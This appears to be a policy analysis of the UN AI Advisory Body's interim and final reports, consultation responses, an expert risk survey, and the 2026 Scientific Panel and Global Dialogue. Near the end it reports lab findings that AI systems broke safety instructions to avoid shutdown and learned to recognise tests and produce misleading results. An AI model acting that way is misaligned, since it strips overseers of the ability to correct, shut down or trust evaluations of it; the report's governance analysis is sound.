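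The count is harsh, since the sixth function includes an emergency response and has the enforcement subfunction attached to it. The second guiding principle also calls for "binding norms enforced by member states". The Advisory Body thus wanted states to enforce norms but left open whether there should be enforcement at the global level. Kiden and her colleagues also wanted binding norms to supplement "non-binding nudges", and they thought states should develop them before the UN did, because public confidence depends on legal systems that can provide remedies. They cited the British Post Office scandal, in which faulty software led to the wrongful conviction of more than 900 people who ran local post offices. The software was an accounting system, not AI, but the case shows how long people can wait for justice when courts rely on faulty software.

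In its statement on the interim report, the technology companies' association CCIA (2024) asked for "flexible approaches" that would support innovation in the different circumstances of UN members. Two years later it warned against overly prescriptive regulation. The APC, by contrast, wanted safety to take precedence over profit. It also wanted developers to halt risky work beyond a threshold set in advance, but didn't say who would set it. The Global Priorities Institute researchers had proposed something close to this out of concern about extinction, whereas the APC based its argument on human rights.

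CCIA and AlgorithmWatch wanted governance to go in opposite directions, so more precise drafting would not have settled this dispute. Each could quote the Advisory Body's statement that it could not "rule out" binding global norms.

### A new body or the existing ones?

The APC accepted that a new body for AI governance might be useful and that the UN would be a suitable home for it, but worried about bureaucracy and cost. It blamed the failings of existing UN processes largely on a lack of political commitment and funding, and a new body could easily have the same problems.

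The OECD (2024) made the most concrete case for existing institutions. It went through all 15 subfunctions and listed what it was already doing. The Advisory Body wanted a public review of AI policies at least every six months, and the OECD had a database of over 1,000 policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions, formally updated every six months. It also had an expert group on AI futures for horizon scanning and a public monitor for incidents. For disputes, 50 countries had contact points that handle complaints about multinational companies outside the courts.

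The OECD had less to list for the later tasks. On emergency response and "off-switches", it could offer only an expert group that was exploring ideas. The overlap was therefore greatest among the tasks the Advisory Body expected to set up within a year, and smallest among those it expected to take more than three. If the UN wanted to avoid duplication, it had more reason to start with the hard tasks than the easy ones.

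The OECD was protecting its own role, but it proposed sharing the work with the UN. It left capacity building, AI for social benefit and human rights law to the UN, and offered to extend its database to the UN members not yet covered. The offer's weakness is that most countries do not belong to the OECD, and exclusion from such groups was a main reason for giving the UN a role.

Nordås wanted UN agencies to handle AI in their own fields, with the World Intellectual Property Organization coordinating on copyright, for example. She said the Advisory Body should first list which problems were new, then create institutions only where there were gaps. This is sensible, but one of her own examples shows how it can fail. She considered the World Trade Organization the best place for rules on data crossing borders, but it had made no progress on them. Her plan also relied on general AI being "most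 likely decades away", a forecast that now looks wrong. If a model can do many kinds of work, it is unclear which agency should handle it.

The Advisory Body's members could reply that they wanted a network of old and new institutions, and that their terms of reference told them to avoid duplication. The OECD pointed to existing coordination through a platform where eight organisations, including the UN and UNESCO, met every few months. But nobody at such meetings has authority over the participants. The Advisory Body wrote of "supervisory" functions without saying who would supervise whom, so respondents had to guess how much power they were being asked to accept.

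### Who gets a seat?

Kaye noted that the fourth guiding principle promises multi-stakeholder "collaboration", which may mean less than the multi-stakeholder governance that helped to build the internet. He wanted civil society groups, academics and technical experts to be accredited participants who could also chair meetings. Davies (2024), in *Response to UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, asked for institutions that could put the first principle, on inclusion, into practice. Derechos Digitales suggested equal participation for people who join online and respect for the nomination processes that civil society and other groups already run.

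The Advisory Body proposed that international organisations, governments and the private sector bear "primary responsibility" for the functions, while civil society gathers evidence and holds them to account. AlgorithmWatch objected that private companies should not be the ones introducing governance measures. CCIA later asked for industry to take part "on equal footing with governments". The International Labour Organization, which the Advisory Body named as one possible inspiration, doesn't settle who should have which role, because workers and employers have unions and federations to represent them, and the people affected by AI mostly do not.

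### How open should data and models be?

Kaye asked whether protecting personal data or making more data available, both aims of the third guiding principle, should prevail when the two conflict. Derechos Digitales would put protection first, so that nobody could train AI on data from public services without the knowledge and consent of the people concerned. Nordås warned that forcing platforms to share data with start-ups could breach privacy and security rules. Kiden and her colleagues sought a compromise and listed alternatives to a data commons, including cooperatives, in which people pool their data, and trusts, in which a steward manages it for them.

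Respondents disagreed about whether open-source models mainly spread power or danger. The APC wanted the Advisory Body to promote open source as a means of inclusive collaboration, not just as a cheap option. Kiden and her colleagues accepted sharing models but wanted protection against misuse, whereas the Global Priorities Institute group wanted the UN to stop promoting open source. Nordås found the interim report "somewhat incoherent" because it seemed to advocate open source in some places and caution against it in others. She thought the Advisory Body's members were right not to take a side yet. They had promised to study the question further and to look at intellectual property, where courts were already hearing cases on whether developers may train AI on copyrighted media and music.

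## What did the final report change, and what has been built since?

In the roughly nine months between its two reports, the Advisory Body received more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. Its members also held "deep dives", expert discussions of a single subject, with more than 500 participants. The Advisory Body counted 18 of these, though an annex to the final report lists 19. Three were on peace and security, two on agriculture and two on standards. The others covered subjects including children, gender and faith.

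No session was about AI safety, existential risk or the moral standing of AI systems. The Global Priorities Institute researchers had requested the last two topics. The closest sessions were on standards and on open-source models.

### What 348 experts worried about

In May 2024 the UN technology envoy's office ran a poll called the Risk Global Pulse Check for the Advisory Body. It received answers from 348 AI experts in 68 countries. The main question was how concerned they were that each of 14 kinds of harm would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread in the next 18 months".

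The most common concern was damage to the integrity of information, for example through disinformation, with 78% of respondents concerned or very concerned. The figure was 75% for states' use of AI in armed conflict, 74% for inequality arising from control over AI, and 72% for malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. Only two harms concerned fewer than half of respondents. About 42% were concerned about unintended autonomous actions, including loss of human control, and about 38% about unintended interactions among AI systems.

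The organisers invited people from their own networks and then looked for more in regions with few respondents. The survey therefore reflects the experts the UN could reach, and its averages depend on who they were. Women were more concerned than men about every harm listed. On unintended autonomous actions, respondents from outside the UN's Western group averaged 3.28 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.95 for those within it.

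The low ranking of autonomous actions is weak evidence about longer-term risk. The question covered only the 18 months to November 2025, so an expert who feared losing control of AI in 2030 could honestly have answered "not concerned". Even the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 fell outside that window. The question was also whether harms would grow, not how bad they could become, and a scale from "not concerned" to "very concerned" gave experts no way to express a small chance of an irreversible disaster. For such a short period, 42% is fairly high.

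### From seven functions to seven recommendations

The UN released the final report on 19 September 2024. It kept the five guiding principles word for word. The fifth, on the UN Charter and human rights, had received the strongest support in the consultation, but the members still listed it last. The seven functions became seven recommendations, although the two lists don't match one to one.

| Function in the interim report | Closest recommendation in the final report |
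|---|---|
| Assess AI's direction and risks | International scientific panel |
| Make national rules work together | Policy dialogue on AI governance |
| Align standards, safety and risk management | AI standards exchange |
| Help people to develop and use AI | Capacity development network; global AI data framework |
| Pool talent, computing power and data for the SDGs | Capacity development network; global fund for AI |
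| Watch for dangers and respond to emergencies | Voluntary sharing of incidents within the policy dialogue |
| Hold states and companies to agreed norms | None |

The seventh recommendation is a small AI office in the UN Secretariat whose only job is to support the other recommendations. In its press release on the final report, the United Nations (2024) accurately described the proposals as "light institutional mechanisms".

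The panel would have 30 to 50 members and report once a year, less often than the six-monthly assessments in the interim report. It would also publish quarterly digests on AI for the SDGs and extra reports when new risks emerged. The standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards. This was needed because the main international bodies had adopted 117 AI standards by June 2024, up from 3 in 2018, and still had no agreed definition of terms such as "fairness" and "safety".

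The clearest addition in the final report was the data framework. Respondents had asked how the third guiding principle, on governing data, would work in practice. The members answered with common standards for the origin and use of training data, and thought model contracts might be enough, without binding law.

The fund was meant to help countries that could not otherwise get computing power, data or training. The UN AI Advisory Body estimated that the fund would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies. The existing fund it cited as an example, the UN's Joint SDG Fund, had received only $83,155 from companies since 2017.

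A second poll, of about 120 experts, supports the case for such help. Some 46% thought AI was likely to make a major contribution to the SDGs within three years in richer countries, but only 21% thought so for poorer ones. The poll closed on 21 August 2024, ten days before the report was due, which was probably too late to have had much influence on the recommendations.

The final report dropped the interim report's idea of a Global AI Governance Framework. The body's members wrote that global governance of every aspect of AI was "impossible and undesirable", given how far states' interests diverge.

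The final report cut back the sixth function most. The interim report had proposed international monitoring and an emergency capacity with "off-switches". Under the final report, states would instead voluntarily use the policy dialogue to share significant incidents that their own agencies had struggled to handle. They would not share near misses, and because the forum would meet only twice a year, it could discuss most emergencies only after they were over. The final report made no recommendation on enforcement.

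The UN AI Advisory Body attributed this to the feedback. Respondents had argued that treaty obligations must come before any institution to monitor or enforce them, and that nobody had yet made the case for such institutions. Inspectors do need rules to inspect against, but that is a reason to start negotiating rules, and the only treaty the members called for was one on autonomous weapons, which 120 states already supported. Other respondents had asked for a new body with "muscle and teeth".

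### An international AI agency?

The Advisory Body's terms of reference had raised the possibility of a new international agency, so the members discussed one in the final report, under the heading "An international AI agency?". They decided not to recommend one for the time being. In their view, nobody had made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They preferred proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

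They also doubted that existing agencies were good models. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) rests on a bargain in which states get help with peaceful nuclear technology and promise not to make weapons from it. Nuclear technology depends on particular materials, mostly under state control, and the weapons are expensive and hard to hide. AI, by contrast, has countless uses, companies hold much of the expertise, and turning it into a weapon may be cheap and easy to hide.

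That comparison works for AI in general but less well for frontier AI. The members noted that the most advanced systems were becoming more expensive even as any given system became cheaper. Those systems also depend on scarce chips from a few suppliers. An agency that monitored only the largest models would have a much easier task than one that monitored all AI.

What would reopen the question? The UN AI Advisory Body gave three possible thresholds:

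- the prospect that somebody will develop AI systems that nobody can control or contain
- the deployment of systems that investigators cannot trace back to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which the members said no current system showed

An agency could then set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify that states were meeting their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. But the members named nobody to judge whether the world had crossed a threshold. The scientific panel could commission research on the question, and governments would decide whether to begin. The first threshold is especially hard to apply because it requires only a "prospect", and some consultation respondents believed it already existed.

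In the final report, the members warned that because AI is fast and opaque, a response that begins only when a threat emerges may come too late. They proposed giving experts a "watching brief". But the interim report had put enforcement, verification and emergency response more than 36 months away. If that estimate was right, the experts would have to give their warning at least three years before the agency was needed.

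The final report also mentions extinction. The members wrote that in their consultations they had met people who expected boundless benefits and others "wary of darker futures, of division and unemployment, and even extinction". They did not say who was right, and explained that they had focused on "near-term opportunities and risks, based on science". The interim report had applied the precautionary principle to AI, but the final report mentions it only in a footnote on environmental law.

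The final report no longer describes existential risk, to which the interim report gave a single sentence, among the risks of AI. Its revised box of risks still has no entry for loss of control, although the members' own poll had asked about it. But the final report drops the remark that people dispute whether to assess such threats at all, makes uncontrollable AI a possible reason to create an agency, and suggests in another footnote that the policy dialogue could debate a ban on developing it.

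### What respondents got

The final report corrects several omissions that David Kaye had criticised. It mentions the UN human rights office throughout, as a source of staff for the AI office and a participant in the standards exchange. It also cites the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Its box of risks includes a separate category for environmental harm, which covers the use of energy, water and materials. The report also lists competition law as a possible topic for workshops.

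On safety, the UN AI Advisory Body wrote that the UN could offer a "uniquely trusted 'safe harbour'" where researchers exchange ideas on the state of the art. This sentence closely resembles one in Apollo Research's proposal for an AI observatory, and is the clearest sign that a submission may have shaped the text on safety. The resemblance suggests influence but does not prove it, because "safe harbour" is a common expression and the members heard from hundreds of people. They did not adopt the proposed observatory, which would have included a database of incidents and near misses.

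The final report adopted less of what the Global Priorities Institute researchers wanted. Its first guiding principle still calls for governance "by and for the benefit of all", although they had wanted to remove "by and". The fund would include a repository of AI models, and the members sought a middle way between open and closed systems, which they called "meaningful openness". The report moved towards the researchers' position on one point, proposing that the AI office make "risk thresholds and safety frameworks across jurisdictions" an early topic for the policy dialogue. But it did not ask states to commit in advance to what they would do when a model crossed such a threshold.

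### What the UN has built

Three days after the final report came out, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. They promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. They also called on standards bodies to work together, and the only financing options they asked for were voluntary. Governments had been negotiating the text for months, so earlier drafts and briefings by the Advisory Body probably influenced it more than the final report did.

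The General Assembly took another 11 months to agree on how the two new bodies would work, which it did in resolution 79/325 in August 2025. In February 2026 it voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the US delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel nevertheless includes two Americans, though nobody from the Advisory Body.

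The Scientific Panel follows the recommendation closely. Its size is within the proposed range, its members serve in a personal capacity, and they report every year. They may describe evidence and disagreement but not prescribe policy. They first met in March 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. On 1 July, they published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

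The panel was much more direct about extreme risk than the Advisory Body had been. It wrote in its executive summary that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It said that people with little skill might use AI for cyberattacks or in biotechnology. It also found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking". In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and leading systems were getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results.

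Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026) summarised the message as there being no guarantee against catastrophic harm. The executive summary makes the narrower claim that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which act on their own towards a goal, will follow instructions. An agent can break an instruction without causing a catastrophe, but the panel did connect the two. It wrote that the risk of losing control grows as people give systems more freedom to act, and that society should not deploy systems "with a potential for catastrophic harm".

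Bengio had warned of such risks for years, which may partly explain the emphasis. But the text represents a broad consensus of 40 people from 37 countries, though no member had to endorse every point. The evidence had also changed since 2024, when AI agents were mostly a forecast. The panel acknowledged what it did not know, such as how far AI had increased the danger of biological attacks by non-state groups.

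The panel described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but may be too late by the time it exists. The Advisory Body had met the same problem when it discussed an agency. The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, so it cannot tell governments how to resolve the dilemma.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met on 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. The UN expected more than 30 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to attend. Delegates had less than a week to absorb the panel's findings. The second meeting will take place in New York in May 2027, and the panel's next annual report will inform it, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The Advisory Body had wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year.

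The other recommendations have made less progress. In July 2026 the Scientific Panel still described the global fund as "proposed by the UN Secretary-General". The standards exchange exists in a modest form. The ITU and its partner organisations set up a shared database of AI standards and held a standards summit in Seoul in December 2025. There is no separate AI office, but the technology envoy's office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in January 2025, and AI is part of its work.

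### Against the timetable

The interim report estimated how long each task would take to set up. Here is the record, assuming those periods began when the report came out.

| Task | Estimate | Latest date | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | 6–12 months | December 2024 | First report in July 2026 |
| Convening and international learning | 6–12 months | December 2024 | First Global Dialogue in July 2026 |
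| Standard setting | 12–24 months | December 2025 | Shared database and summit in 2025 |
| Capacity building | 12–24 months | December 2025 | Global fund still a proposal in July 2026 |
| Norm elaboration | 24–36 months | December 2026 | No UN negotiations on a general AI treaty |
| Enforcement, emergency response and verification | More than 36 months | None given | No UN body with these powers |

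The two easiest tasks finished about a year and a half late, mostly because governments took 20 months from the interim report to agree on the terms of the Scientific Panel. The panel published its first assessment a little over ten months after that. The Advisory Body's estimate was therefore about right for the work itself, but it allowed far too little time for governments to agree. The harder tasks need more agreement, so they could be delayed longer. Even if governments decided on enforcement in December 2026 and the original estimate held, the system would not be ready before the end of 2029.
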